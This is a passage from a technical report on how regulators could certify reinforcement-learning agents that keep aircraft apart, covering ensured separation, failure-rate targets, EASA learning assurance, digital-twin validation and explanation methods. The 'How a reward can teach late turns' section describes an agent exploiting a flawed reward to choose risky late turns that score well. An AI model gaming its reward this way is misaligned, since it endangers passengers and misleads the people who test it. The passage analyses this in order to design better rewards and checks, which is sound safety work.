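A property is verifiable if someone can prove it or measure it, so the requirement has to name a quantity, a limit and the conditions in which the limit applies. For example, "keeps aircraft safely apart in busy traffic" is too vague to test, but it could be rewritten as "keeps every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, with up to 12 aircraft in the sector".

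Engineers use verification to check whether they built an item correctly and validation to check whether they built the correct item. An agent can meet a precise but wrong requirement, such as "no loss of separation", in every test and still be dangerous.

Suppose one airliner is level at 30,000 feet and another is climbing from 27,000 to 33,000 feet across its path. The agent plans to wait a minute and then instruct the climbing aircraft to level off at 29,000 feet. In the simulator the instruction always arrives, so the aircraft never lose separation. In real traffic another pilot's transmission could block the instruction, and the climbing aircraft would continue through 30,000 feet.

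A British trainee would learn to clear the second aircraft only to 29,000 feet, and to let it climb further once the two had passed each other. Carvell and colleagues describe this method, called ensured separation, as fail-safe.

An applicant can turn it into a testable condition. After each instruction, every pair of aircraft must satisfy

$$h_{ij}(t,w) \ge 5 \text{ NM} \quad \text{or} \quad v_{ij}(t,w) \ge 1000 \text{ ft}$$

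for every time $t$ up to a horizon $T$ and every disturbance $w$ in a stated set $W$, with no further instructions. Here $h_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between aircraft $i$ and $j$. The set $W$ contains ordinary uncertainties such as wind, climb rate and slow responses by pilots. The horizon should last at least until another controller takes responsibility for the aircraft.

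Disturbances can reduce separation below the minimum even when the forecast satisfies it. Suppose two aircraft are on courses at right angles, both forecast to fly at 450 knots. The one that will cross first is ten minutes from the crossing point, and the forecast has them passing 6 miles apart. If that aircraft flies 10 knots slower than forecast, they will pass only 4.7 miles apart. A forecast of 6 miles therefore does not ensure separation when made ten minutes ahead.

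Ensured separation also gives testers more to check. In 100 episodes the Bluebird agent issued about 8,100 instructions, and testers could have checked the condition after each one. Counting losses of separation gave only 100 results. The 8,100 checks would not be independent, but they could reveal dangerous patterns in the agent's instructions that happened not to cause a loss.

The requirement needs some exceptions. Aircraft may enter the sector already in conflict, or a crew may have to descend in an emergency, and the agent then needs time to restore ensured separation. Two possible requirements are:

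- The agent shall establish ensured separation for the next ten minutes within 30 seconds of accepting an aircraft, for speed errors of up to 20 knots and pilot delays of up to 20 seconds.
- No instruction shall remove ensured separation from a pair of aircraft that already has it.

### From a fatal accident rate to a failure rate

A requirement that allows no failures may be impossible to demonstrate, so the applicant also needs a tolerable failure rate. The usual starting point is the target level of safety set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. For en-route airspace, ICAO's planning guidance gives this level as 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

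The target applies separately to collisions through loss of lateral, longitudinal and vertical separation. ICAO intended it for planners deciding how closely aircraft may fly. It covers far more than the failures of one piece of software, and it is not a certification threshold for a learned agent. A European air traffic provider could use it to help set the safety criteria that Regulation 2017/373 requires for a change to its functional system.

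To get from accidents to failures, the applicant divides the target by the chance that an unresolved conflict ends in a collision. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the tolerable rate is

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-9}}{10^{-4}} = 5 \times 10^{-5}$$

unresolved conflicts per flight hour, or 5 in 100,000 hours.

The result depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is only an illustration. A rough calculation suggests that it is too optimistic if nobody intervenes. The calculation treats two airliners at the same assigned height as discs 50 metres across, and assumes that their centres are equally likely to pass at any distance up to 5 nautical miles (9,260 metres). The aircraft touch if their centres pass within 50 metres of each other, and the chance of that is about 1 in 185. If small height errors prevent contact half the time, the chance falls to about 1 in 370.

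If one aircraft is climbing or descending, the height difference as they pass could be anything up to 1,000 feet. They could collide only if the difference were about 45 feet or less, which reduces the chance to roughly 1 in 4,000.

| Chance that an unresolved conflict ends in collision | Tolerable rate from all causes | Tolerable rate if the agent may use a tenth of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (illustrative) | One per 20,000 flight hours | One per 200,000 flight hours |
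| 1 in 4,000 (one aircraft climbing or descending) | One per 50,000 flight hours | One per 500,000 flight hours |
| 1 in 370 (both level at the same height) | One per 540,000 flight hours | One per 5.4 million flight hours |

The last column allows for other causes of collision, such as a pilot flying to the wrong level. ICAO's collision-risk methods count a mid-air collision as two fatal accidents, one for each aircraft, which would halve all the tolerable rates.

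The figure of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable only if something usually intervenes before the aircraft collide. On-board collision avoidance might do so, but the applicant should not claim credit for it, because ICAO's procedures require controllers to separate aircraft the same way whether or not they carry the equipment. An applicant for an adviser or a supervised system could claim credit for the controller, with evidence of how often controllers catch the agent's mistakes in time. An applicant for an autonomous system has no controller to claim credit for, and should start from the lower rows of the table.

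Testers may find it easier to work with a rate per conflict. If a sector produces one conflict for every ten flight hours, 5 unresolved conflicts in 100,000 hours means 1 in 2,000. Taken at face value, the Bluebird agent's one loss of separation in 100 episodes is 20 times that rate, even if every episode contained a conflict. (How many hours of testing it takes to demonstrate such a rate is a separate problem.)

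### Whether good results can replace understanding

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would object to an agent that met its numerical requirement if nobody could explain how it chose its turns. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about EASA's proposed rules, the association calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also warns that AI may stop giving answers at the limits of its operational design domain, or invent solutions without telling the user. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system, with humans as the only decision-makers.

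The pilots have a good argument that measured performance describes only the situations testers tried, whereas understanding the mechanism gives testers a reason to expect similar behaviour elsewhere. With conventional safety-critical software, engineers can trace the code to requirements and look for code that serves no purpose. They cannot search a neural network for unintended behaviour in the same way, because a single weight does not correspond to a single requirement. A flaw in the network would also be present in every sector that used it, unlike a bad habit confined to one controller.

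One objection to requiring full comprehension is that nobody can fully comprehend a large neural network, so the requirement would ban the technology. EASA accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges that its assurance process may not make a neural network's inner design sufficiently transparent, and that applicants may not always be able to open the black box. It calls the remaining danger residual risk, and expects applicants to minimise it and then mitigate what is left.

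Defenders of performance evidence can also point out that regulators license controllers without understanding their brains. But examiners have long experience of how people apply what they have learned, so they can expect a trainee who has mastered the basic exercises to realise that a slower aircraft changes the problem. The Bluebird network cannot take an aircraft's speed into account because it does not receive the speed as an input.

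For now, EASA is limiting the harm a poorly understood system could do. Issue 02 still excludes supervised learning from SWAL 1 and 2, and it restricts unsupervised learning to SWAL 4. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules also limit how critical these systems can be at first and do not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation.

This compromise could work for an adviser at SWAL 3, if trials show that controllers reject its bad suggestions. It is much less useful for an autonomous agent, which might be allowed one unresolved conflict in millions of flight hours. Neither good results in a few thousand simulated hours nor an explanation of each turn could establish that rate. The applicant would need to prove specific properties, such as that no instruction removes ensured separation. Such proofs are possible in principle without understanding what every weight does.

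## Checking the training process and the simulator

Regulators faced a similar problem with conventional software. Testing alone could not show that a program would fail less than once in millions of hours, so regulators also examine how engineers built it. The engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it.

Suppose one line of code turns an aircraft 10 degrees right whenever the program predicts it will pass less than 5 miles from another aircraft. If the tests never run that line, the engineers have missed a test or a requirement, or the line should not be there.

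Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither check works on a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. A test with two aircraft flying safely apart would run the same code as a test with two aircraft about to collide.

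The conventional checks still work on the code around the network, such as the Bluebird code that adds small turns together. EASA treats the trained model and the code that processes its inputs and outputs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the trained part, it has developed learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the data, the training and the resulting model.

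### The steps of learning assurance

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. One example of a trained component is a model in Project Bluebird's simulator that learned from radar recordings how airliners descend.

The engineers first turn the system's requirements into requirements for the model, stating where it must work, how accurate it must be and what data it needs. This step produces a reviewed set of requirements and a description of the operational design domain. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) requires the descent model to be at least more accurate than BADA, Eurocontrol's standard model of aircraft performance. A model could beat BADA and still be too inaccurate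 for separating aircraft, so a regulator should also want error limits in feet and knots.

The next step is data management. The Bluebird team trained a separate model for each aircraft type on flights from July to September 2019, so the data provides no direct evidence about winter. Such data also contains errors that a simple filter would miss. For example, a controller's system may record "descend when ready" as "descend now", and the simulated aircraft would start descending too early. The team corrects the label by using the radar track to measure how long the pilot waited. The evidence from this step is a record of where the data came from and how the engineers changed it, with checks that the data is accurate and covers the design domain.

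During training, the engineers record the model's structure, settings, software versions and random starting values so that an auditor can trace the finished model back to its data. The Bluebird team trains on 80 per cent of the flights and tests on the other 20 per cent. If an applicant claims that the training software reliably produces a safe model, EASA expects the applicant to qualify that software. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA would prefer applicants to rely on the training software as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model.

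Engineers verify the model by testing it on data not used in training. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real traffic. The average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed, against 23.0 for BADA, and 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, against 1,009. This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute, if it persisted, would put an aircraft 1,000 feet from its forecast height in under two minutes. The test week also began on 1 July 2019, within the period that supplied the training data. A regulator should ask whether the test used only held-out flights, and should ask for results from another season.

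During implementation, engineers move the model from the training server to the hardware that will run it in service. They may compress the model or round its weights to fit, which can change some of its outputs. To show that the conversion did not degrade the model, they should run both versions on the same situations and examine every disagreement.

Finally, the engineers verify the whole system, including the radar feed, the surrounding code and the link to the aircraft, by testing it against the original system requirements. The system can fail these tests even if the network passed all of its own. For instance, if the link delivers "turn right 10 degrees" twice, the aircraft turns 20 degrees.

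Engineers have already applied much of this to small systems. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for a neural network that suggests cruising levels to pilots, at the second-lowest assurance level for aircraft equipment. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, followed EASA's process for a network that identifies aircraft lights from their electrical properties, and reported meeting key objectives. Collins could check its network's answers against the slower algorithm it replaced, and Luettig and colleagues could check theirs against laboratory measurements of each light. A separation agent is harder to check this way because there are usually several acceptable answers and engineers have no list of them.

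### What takes the place of the data

A reinforcement learning agent also has no fixed dataset, and the situations it trains on change as it learns. Early in training, the policy repeatedly steers aircraft into each other, so it trains on many last-second emergencies. Once it improves, it rarely encounters them, and its responses to them may get worse without anyone noticing. A log of every situation in training therefore cannot be used to determine where the finished policy is competent.

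Counting situations does not solve the problem either. One method in EASA's guidance divides the range of inputs into boxes and checks that the data fills them. The Bluebird agent has ten inputs, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10 billion boxes. The 30 million steps in its second stage of training could have filled at most 0.3 per cent of them. Many boxes describe impossible situations, but the applicant would have to show which ones.

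An assessor can instead examine the things that generated the agent's experience:

| Object | What can go wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Aircraft climb, turn or respond unrealistically | Comparisons with recorded flights, by aircraft type and manoeuvre |
| Scenario generator | Some kinds of conflict rarely or never appear | Saved scenarios, with counts for each part of the design domain |
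| Reward | Unsafe behaviour earns the highest score | Scores for safe and unsafe solutions to the same conflict, reviewed by controllers |
| Training run | The same settings give a good policy once and a poor one the next time | Results from several runs with different random starting values |

The last row can be expensive. Ten runs of the Bluebird agent's second stage of training would take about 600 hours on a server.

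### How a reward can teach late turns

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, and the agent can turn one of them 30 degrees. The reward deducts 100 points for a loss of separation and 0.1 points for every six seconds the aircraft spends off its route, but it has no term for near misses.

If the aircraft completes its turn when the two are 40 miles apart, they pass 10.4 miles apart. The aircraft spends about 53 steps off its route, including the return, and loses 5.3 points. If it completes the turn at 19.5 miles, they pass 5.05 miles apart and it loses only 2.6 points. Neither turn leads to a loss of separation in a simulator where pilots respond instantly, so training pushes the policy towards the late turn. The late turn would still score better on average even if one in 40 ended in a loss of separation.

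The Bluebird safety term changes this because it depends on a forecast. It deducts between 0.7 and 0.9 points at every step while the aircraft are on course to collide. At full weight, it would deduct about 11 points for waiting from 40 miles to 19.5, far more than the time saved is worth.

Agents that do not learn can also keep aircraft apart without ensuring their safety. Carvell and colleagues report that the rules-based agent Hawk maintained separation throughout an assessment, but instructors noted six failures to ensure separation. A reward that counted only losses of separation would have given Hawk a perfect safety score.

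If testers check for ensured separation with the same forecasting code that the reward uses, an error in that code could distort the agent's training and also cause the tests to miss the resulting faults. Testers therefore need forecasting code written by someone else, with wider allowances for uncertainty. The Bluebird simulator has a "technical safety" measure with such allowances, but an assessor should check whether it shares code with the reward.

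### Where the scenarios come from

Even with a good reward, an agent cannot learn about conflicts it never meets in training. Bluebird researchers can generate scenarios from real or simplified sectors, and they have used large language models to turn written requests into traffic scenarios. Keane and colleagues tested GPT-5 on ten artificial sectors with 2 to 30 aircraft, and it matched every request once they gave it feedback on its mistakes.

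This shows that GPT-5 can follow the requests, but the requests also have to produce realistic traffic. Keane and colleagues propose comparing the scenarios with real traffic from days or sectors that they did not use to choose the requests. The language model also places aircraft on a grid with points 20 miles apart, too coarse to distinguish a pass at 4 miles from one at 6. An assessor should therefore examine the detailed scenarios that the simulator runs. If the applicant saves them, the assessor can do this without establishing how GPT-5 works.

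### Generalisation and robustness

A policy generalises if it performs well in situations that it did not meet in training. EASA's objective LM-04 calls for a quantified bound on how much worse it could do. Statistical learning theory provides such bounds. In a simple one, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the finished policy's failure rates in training scenarios and in new ones, $n$ is the number of independent training scenarios, and $N$ is the number of policies the network could represent.

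The Bluebird network has about 5,200 weights. If each takes up 32 bits, $\ln N$ is about 115,000. The 50,000 hours of training traffic would make 100,000 half-hour scenarios. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the square root is 0.76. A policy that failed in 1 per cent of the training scenarios could therefore fail in up to 77 per cent of new ones without contradicting the bound. More sophisticated bounds are tighter, but this example shows how a valid guarantee may be too loose to be of practical use.

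Fresh test scenarios are much more informative. The policy is already fixed when testers draw them, so $N$ is 1, and with 100,000 scenarios the square root falls to 0.004. But both calculations assume the new scenarios come from the same generator as the ones in the sample. They give no guarantee about real traffic if the generator or the simulator is unrealistic.

Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions are disturbed. Testers can examine it by delaying pilots' responses, adding radar errors or changing climb rates, and increasing each disturbance until the agent fails. In the head-on example, even a short delay would make the late turn fail. The aircraft would pass 4.7 miles apart if the pilot responded six seconds late, and 4.3 miles apart if the pilot responded 12 seconds late. With the early turn, they would still pass 9.6 miles apart after a 12-second delay.

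EASA sponsored the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to research how applicants could produce this evidence. According to EASA, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project investigated practical ways to obtain the bounds in LM-04 and assessed whether verification tools were feasible. They expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and say formal methods and automatically generated tests are still being explored. An applicant can draw on the project's methods but still has to agree with EASA on which ones it will accept.

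### The industry standard

Regulators usually leave such details to industry standards. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has worked on one for machine learning, which will be called both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

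The standard shares EASA's central ideas, including the W and learning assurance. It focuses on developing the machine learning constituent and connecting it to conventional software and hardware. Its first issue leaves out human factors and information security, which EASA's guidance covers along with ethics.

The committee's 2025 draft covered supervised learning up to SWAL 2, but EASA's Issue 02 does not accept supervised learning at that level. A supplier could therefore follow the standard in full and still have its application refused.

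Neither EASA's guidance nor the standard helps much with reinforcement learning yet. EASA has added it to Proposed Issue 03, while the committee has left it for the standard's second issue. By 30 June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The committee would then still have to write the missing guidance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different objection from the FAA, which is concerned that the standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. This approach partly suits reinforcement learning, because testers can examine a frozen policy however it was trained. But the FAA also wants to know how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data, and a reinforcement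 learning agent has no such data. The applicant would have to measure outcomes instead, such as whether each instruction ensures separation.

### The argument for the Bluebird digital twin

Project Bluebird calls its simulator a digital twin because it reproduces the en-route airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre and uses data from that airspace. The twin can replay recorded flights, simulate new ones, and reproduce the exercises that NATS uses to train controllers.

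Keane and colleagues set out a structured argument that the twin is accurate enough for training and testing agents. They follow the information from the real airspace to the agent, comparing their cleaned data with the real world, the twin's replay of flights with the cleaned data, and the twin's forecasts with the replay. They then check whether agents receive complete and timely information. Checking each stage separately helps them find the source of an error. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed, and they can distinguish the resulting error from a bad forecast.

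Small errors can add up along this chain, so the team also needs to compare the final forecasts directly with real flights. Keane and colleagues present their argument as an outline of the evidence they still need to produce, and they do not yet claim to have proved that the twin is good enough.

The most detailed results come from the training college. Carvell and colleagues took instructions that trainees had given in the college simulator, issued them at the same times in the twin, and compared the aircraft's positions. They did this for the three exercises used to assess agents:

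| Exercise | Runs compared | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 NM | 10 feet | 100 per cent |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 NM | 32 feet | 97.9 per cent |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 NM | 37 feet | 92.1 per cent |

An aircraft was within the thresholds if its error never exceeded 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically. Instructors had suggested these thresholds because smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand. Pepper and colleagues found average errors well below the same thresholds in all 31 practice exercises.

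These results support using the twin to run the college's exercises, but they do not show that it can measure separation accurately enough for approval. The thresholds apply to each aircraft separately, so two aircraft could each be 2.4 miles out of position in opposite directions and appear 4.8 miles too far apart. Even errors of 0.26 miles each could make a 4.9-mile pass appear to be 5.4 miles.

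The comparison is also between two simulators, so a perfect match would show only that the twin reproduces the college simulator, including any unrealistic behaviour. The researchers left out aircraft that never entered the training sector and those that received instructions the twin does not support.

The team has compared how long Boeing 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent in simulation and in recorded flights by real aircraft. The share of flights that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The team set no limit for this difference and relied partly on whether the distributions looked similar, so the test had no definite criterion for failing the twin.

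This measure is also not very sensitive to unusual flights. If the twin left out the slowest 1 in 1,000 descents, the figure would change by only about 0.1 percentage points. Those flights could matter a great deal for a separation agent, because a forecast based on normal descents would give the wrong height for the aircraft.

The college comparison has a further weakness for reinforcement learning, because trainees chose the instructions and they control traffic as their instructors taught them. An agent searches for whatever earns a high score, which may include manoeuvres that no trainee would try and that the twin simulates badly. For example, if the twin lets aircraft reverse a turn too quickly, the agent may learn to rely on those turns. Keane and colleagues recognise that the interaction between twin and agent could cause problems even if each passes its own checks. An applicant could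 look for such problems by running the agent's instructions through the college simulator and comparing the results with the twin's, starting with the cases where aircraft pass closest to each other.

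## Explaining the agent's decisions to controllers, engineers and investigators

When the agent lets two simulated aircraft pass too close, engineers need to know why it chose the turn it did. A controller about to approve the same turn needs an explanation within seconds. An investigator may seek one weeks later, with the recordings and a copy of the network to experiment on. Researchers have several methods for explaining the agent's decisions, but each can produce a clear explanation that is wrong.

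Suppose the agent instructs an airliner to turn right 10 degrees. Another aircraft is converging from the left, and the airliner has also drifted slightly left of its route. Either could explain the turn. If the agent was only correcting the drift, it may have missed the conflict, and its next instruction could turn the airliner back towards the other aircraft.

### Which inputs mattered

Gradient saliency measures how much the network's output would change if each input changed slightly. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, apply it to an agent that steers a single aircraft around a no-fly zone. The agent can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or hold its heading. Its network predicts the total future reward of each action, called the Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest. The saliency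 of an input is

$$\text{saliency}_i = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the input and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest Q-value. A computer can calculate these slopes almost as quickly as it runs the network, so a display could show them to a controller with each instruction.

In the test flight, the saliency of the no-fly zone's coordinates was highest while the aircraft was passing the zone, and the target's saliency became dominant afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the target. But the zone they describe has a fixed position. If it never moved in training, its saliency measures how the network responds to a change it was never trained on, which is poor evidence of how the agent avoids the zone. A better test would train the agent with zones in different places and check that its route changes when the zone moves.

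The formula also measures each input's effect on the predicted reward rather than on the choice of action. If moving the converging aircraft a mile closer lowered all three Q-values by 5 points, that aircraft would have a high saliency but no effect on the choice. To explain the choice, an engineer should instead measure how quickly the gap between the two highest Q-values changes with each input. The ranking of the inputs also depends on how the engineer scales them, because a slope per nautical mile is about 6,000 times the same slope per foot.

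Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, use a variant that doesn't rely on the slope at a single point. Their agents keep aircraft apart on crossing routes by changing speed, with a new decision every 12 seconds. To explain a decision, they alter the inputs at random $n$ times, record how the probability of the chosen action changes, and estimate the slope from all the results:

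$$\hat{\gamma} = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(\pi(a\mid s_j)-\pi(a\mid s_0)\bigr)\,(s_j-s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the real situation, $s_j$ is an altered one, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the alterations, which corrects for some inputs varying more than others. Guo and colleagues intend this method for certification agencies, whose analysts have time to study the scores next to a map of the traffic. The analyst decides how far to alter the inputs, and this choice can change the scores. For example, if the agent starts to react when another aircraft comes within 10 miles, and that aircraft is 11 miles away, alterations of half a mile will not reveal the reaction, but alterations of 3 miles will.

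Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Mehmeti and colleagues list SHAP, a common tool for calculating them, among the alternatives to saliency. The value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the network receives only the inputs in $S$. In effect, the analyst adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change when input $i$ arrives.

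Shapley values help when either of two reasons would be enough to produce an instruction. Suppose two aircraft block the path ahead, and either alone would make the agent turn. The agent's preference for turning scores 0 with neither aircraft present and 6 with one or both, so each aircraft has a Shapley value of 3. If the analyst removes one aircraft at a time, the score stays at 6, as though neither mattered. For the same reason, the sample requirement that removing the named aircraft should change the instruction would fail if testers removed only one, so they should remove all the aircraft named in the explanation together.

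An exact calculation for the Bluebird agent's ten inputs needs 1,024 runs of the network, which is manageable for an engineer or investigator. Choosing what to substitute for omitted inputs is harder, because the network cannot run without them. Guo and colleagues' agent, for example, receives position information as well as the distance to each nearby aircraft. Replacing only the distance could create an impossible situation, with two aircraft 4 miles apart according to their positions but 60 miles apart according to the distance input, and the network's output would then mean very little. The analyst can avoid this by removing a whole aircraft at a time.

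Some networks, including Brittain and Wei's later separation agents, have attention layers that give each nearby aircraft a weight and combine information about the aircraft in proportion to those weights. A display could highlight the aircraft with the largest weight without extra computation by the network, but that aircraft may not explain the decision. The weights always add up to 1, so if there is only one other aircraft, it gets the full weight even when it is 80 miles away. Later layers may also not use the information from an aircraft with a large weight. Engineers can use attention weights to decide which aircraft to remove in a test, but should not treat the weights as the test's result.

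### What the agent stood to gain

Knowing that the converging aircraft mattered would not tell an engineer whether the agent weighed the conflict properly against the delay. Reward decomposition addresses this by predicting each part of the reward separately:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{separation}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{route}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{instructions}}(s,a)$$

A display of the route and separation penalties for each action would have exposed the flawed reward that led an agent to turn late in a head-on encounter. With the aircraft 40 miles apart, it would show a route penalty of about 5.3 points for turning now and 2.6 for waiting, with no separation penalty for either. An engineer could see that nothing in the reward favours turning early.

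Engineers have to build the separate predictions into the network before training, because they cannot recover them from a network that outputs only the total. If the agent fails to predict a loss of separation, it will display a zero, which could falsely reassure a controller. Controllers would also need the points converted into miles and minutes to understand them.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

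Guo and colleagues use a different method for pilots and controllers, who need an explanation during operation. They run the trained agent in a simulator, record its actions, and train a soft decision tree to choose the same ones. An ordinary decision tree asks one question at each branch, such as whether another aircraft is within 10 miles. At branch $k$ of a soft tree, a weighted sum of all the inputs determines the probability of going left:

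$$p_k(s)=\sigma(\beta\, w_k\cdot s)$$

Here $w_k$ contains the weights, $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The operator's display shows a picture of the traffic and highlights on it the input with the largest weight at each branch along the path through the tree.

The tree in this display approximates the network, and the highlighted inputs approximate the tree. According to *SkillTree* (2024), keeping only the highest-weighted input at each branch often makes a tree's choices noticeably worse. The operator could therefore see four plausible reasons that would not have led to the instruction.

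A deeper tree can copy the network more closely, but it is harder to read. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests trees on 148,452 recorded decisions from a simple game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The error generally fell as the trees grew to eight levels, and the soft trees were most accurate at nine. A nine-level soft tree for the Bluebird agent's ten inputs could have 511 branches with 11 numbers each. That is more than 5,600 numbers, compared with about 5,200 in the network itself, and a single path through the tree would involve 99 of them.

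Overall accuracy can also hide errors where they matter most. Suppose engineers compare a tree with the network in 100,000 recorded situations:

| Situations | Number | Tree and network agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99,000 | 94,800 | 95.8 per cent |
| Close encounters | 1,000 | 200 | 20 per cent |
| All | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95 per cent |

In ordinary traffic the agent mostly follows routes, so the tree has learned to turn aircraft back towards the centreline. In close encounters the agent turns aircraft away from each other, but the tree's training data contains few such cases. The tree's 95 per cent score would look good in an application, even though its explanations would be wrong in at least four out of five close encounters.

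Some of the 200 agreements would also be coincidences. For the airliner that drifted left of its route, for example, the network chooses a right turn to avoid the other aircraft, but the tree chooses it to correct the drift. The display would highlight the centreline, and checking that the tree and network chose the same action would not reveal the mistake. The applicant could hide the explanation whenever the tree and network disagree, but controllers would then get none in 80 per cent of close encounters.

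Engineers should include many more close encounters in the training data and report separately how often the tree agrees with the network in them. If the tree matches the network in all 59 independent close encounters tested, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would match in at least 95 per cent of similar ones. Successive radar updates from one encounter don't count as independent.

Another option is to train the tree to maximize reward, as in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), rather than to match as many of the network's actions as possible. This gives more weight to errors in dangerous situations, so the tree should be a better replacement for the network, but it may be a worse explanation of it. If the network turns too late and the tree learns to turn earlier, an engineer who studies the tree will not find the network's fault.

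### Using a policy that people can read

The applicant could put the readable policy itself into service, so no one would need to check that a copy matches the original. *SkillTree* does this by training a soft decision tree as the policy and then converting it into a shallow ordinary one. The tree selects a "skill", a learned pattern of behaviour, so an engineer who can follow every branch still has to find out what each skill does.

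*Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning agent that can also be used to tune the settings of a conventional algorithm. The algorithm treats aircraft like electric charges that repel each other, while their destinations attract them. The agent mainly adjusts the separation to aim for and how far ahead to act, as *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) explains. An engineer can read a setting such as "aim for 6.6 miles" and test the values on either side of it. However, the agent can only do what the algorithm allows, and simple rules can still have unexpected results when a dozen aircraft repel each other at once.

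Nunes and colleagues also give their networks an input that controllers can read, a diagram of the headings and speeds open to an aircraft, with the ones that would cause a conflict marked as forbidden zones. A controller who sees the same diagram can check whether the suggested heading is clear. The diagram omits altitude and does not show when to turn the aircraft back to its route. It also does not show which of its 8,192 pixels determined the network's choice.

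### Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the instruction. An unfaithful explanation can still make sense to a controller, so engineers have to test explanations against the network.

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the inputs it ranks highest, by realistic amounts, count how often the agent's instruction changes, and then do the same with the inputs it ranks lowest. If the two counts are similar, the ranking does not show which inputs affect the decision most. The test should also change inputs in combination, because when two aircraft block the same path, moving only one may leave the instruction unchanged.

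Engineers can also test the explanation method on cases where they know the right answer. They could add an input of random numbers before training, then check that the explanations of a well-trained policy give it almost no importance. They could scramble the network's weights and reject any method whose explanations stay the same. They could also train a network to imitate Hawk, the rule-based Bluebird agent, and count how often the method identifies the aircraft that triggered Hawk's rule. A good score on this last test would be encouraging, but a reinforcement learning agent might use its inputs quite differently from the imitating network.

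Investigators are in the best position to get a faithful explanation of the agent's decision. They can load the recorded situation into the same version of the network, move the other aircraft 5 miles away, and see whether the agent still turns the airliner. They don't need a decision tree or saliency map for this. They should also recover whatever explanation the controller saw, since a false one may have contributed to the accident.

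Patterns that hold across many situations are more useful for approval than explanations of single instructions. Guo and colleagues look for such patterns in their agents' speed changes, and *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* takes a similar approach to a policy for climbing and descending in urban airspace. Engineers can turn a pattern into a prediction and test it on new traffic.

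### What happened when controllers saw explanations

SESAR, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management, has funded three projects that gave controllers explanations. One of them, ARTIMATION, aimed to make AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable", as one of its researchers told CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, but its results were almost the opposite.

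In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Each participant watched 45 seconds of traffic containing a conflict, then studied a computer's solution for 30 to 60 seconds and drew their own. One display showed only the solution's new paths, instructions and smallest distance between the aircraft. A heat map added the safe and unsafe paths the computer had explored. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest workable option.

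Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

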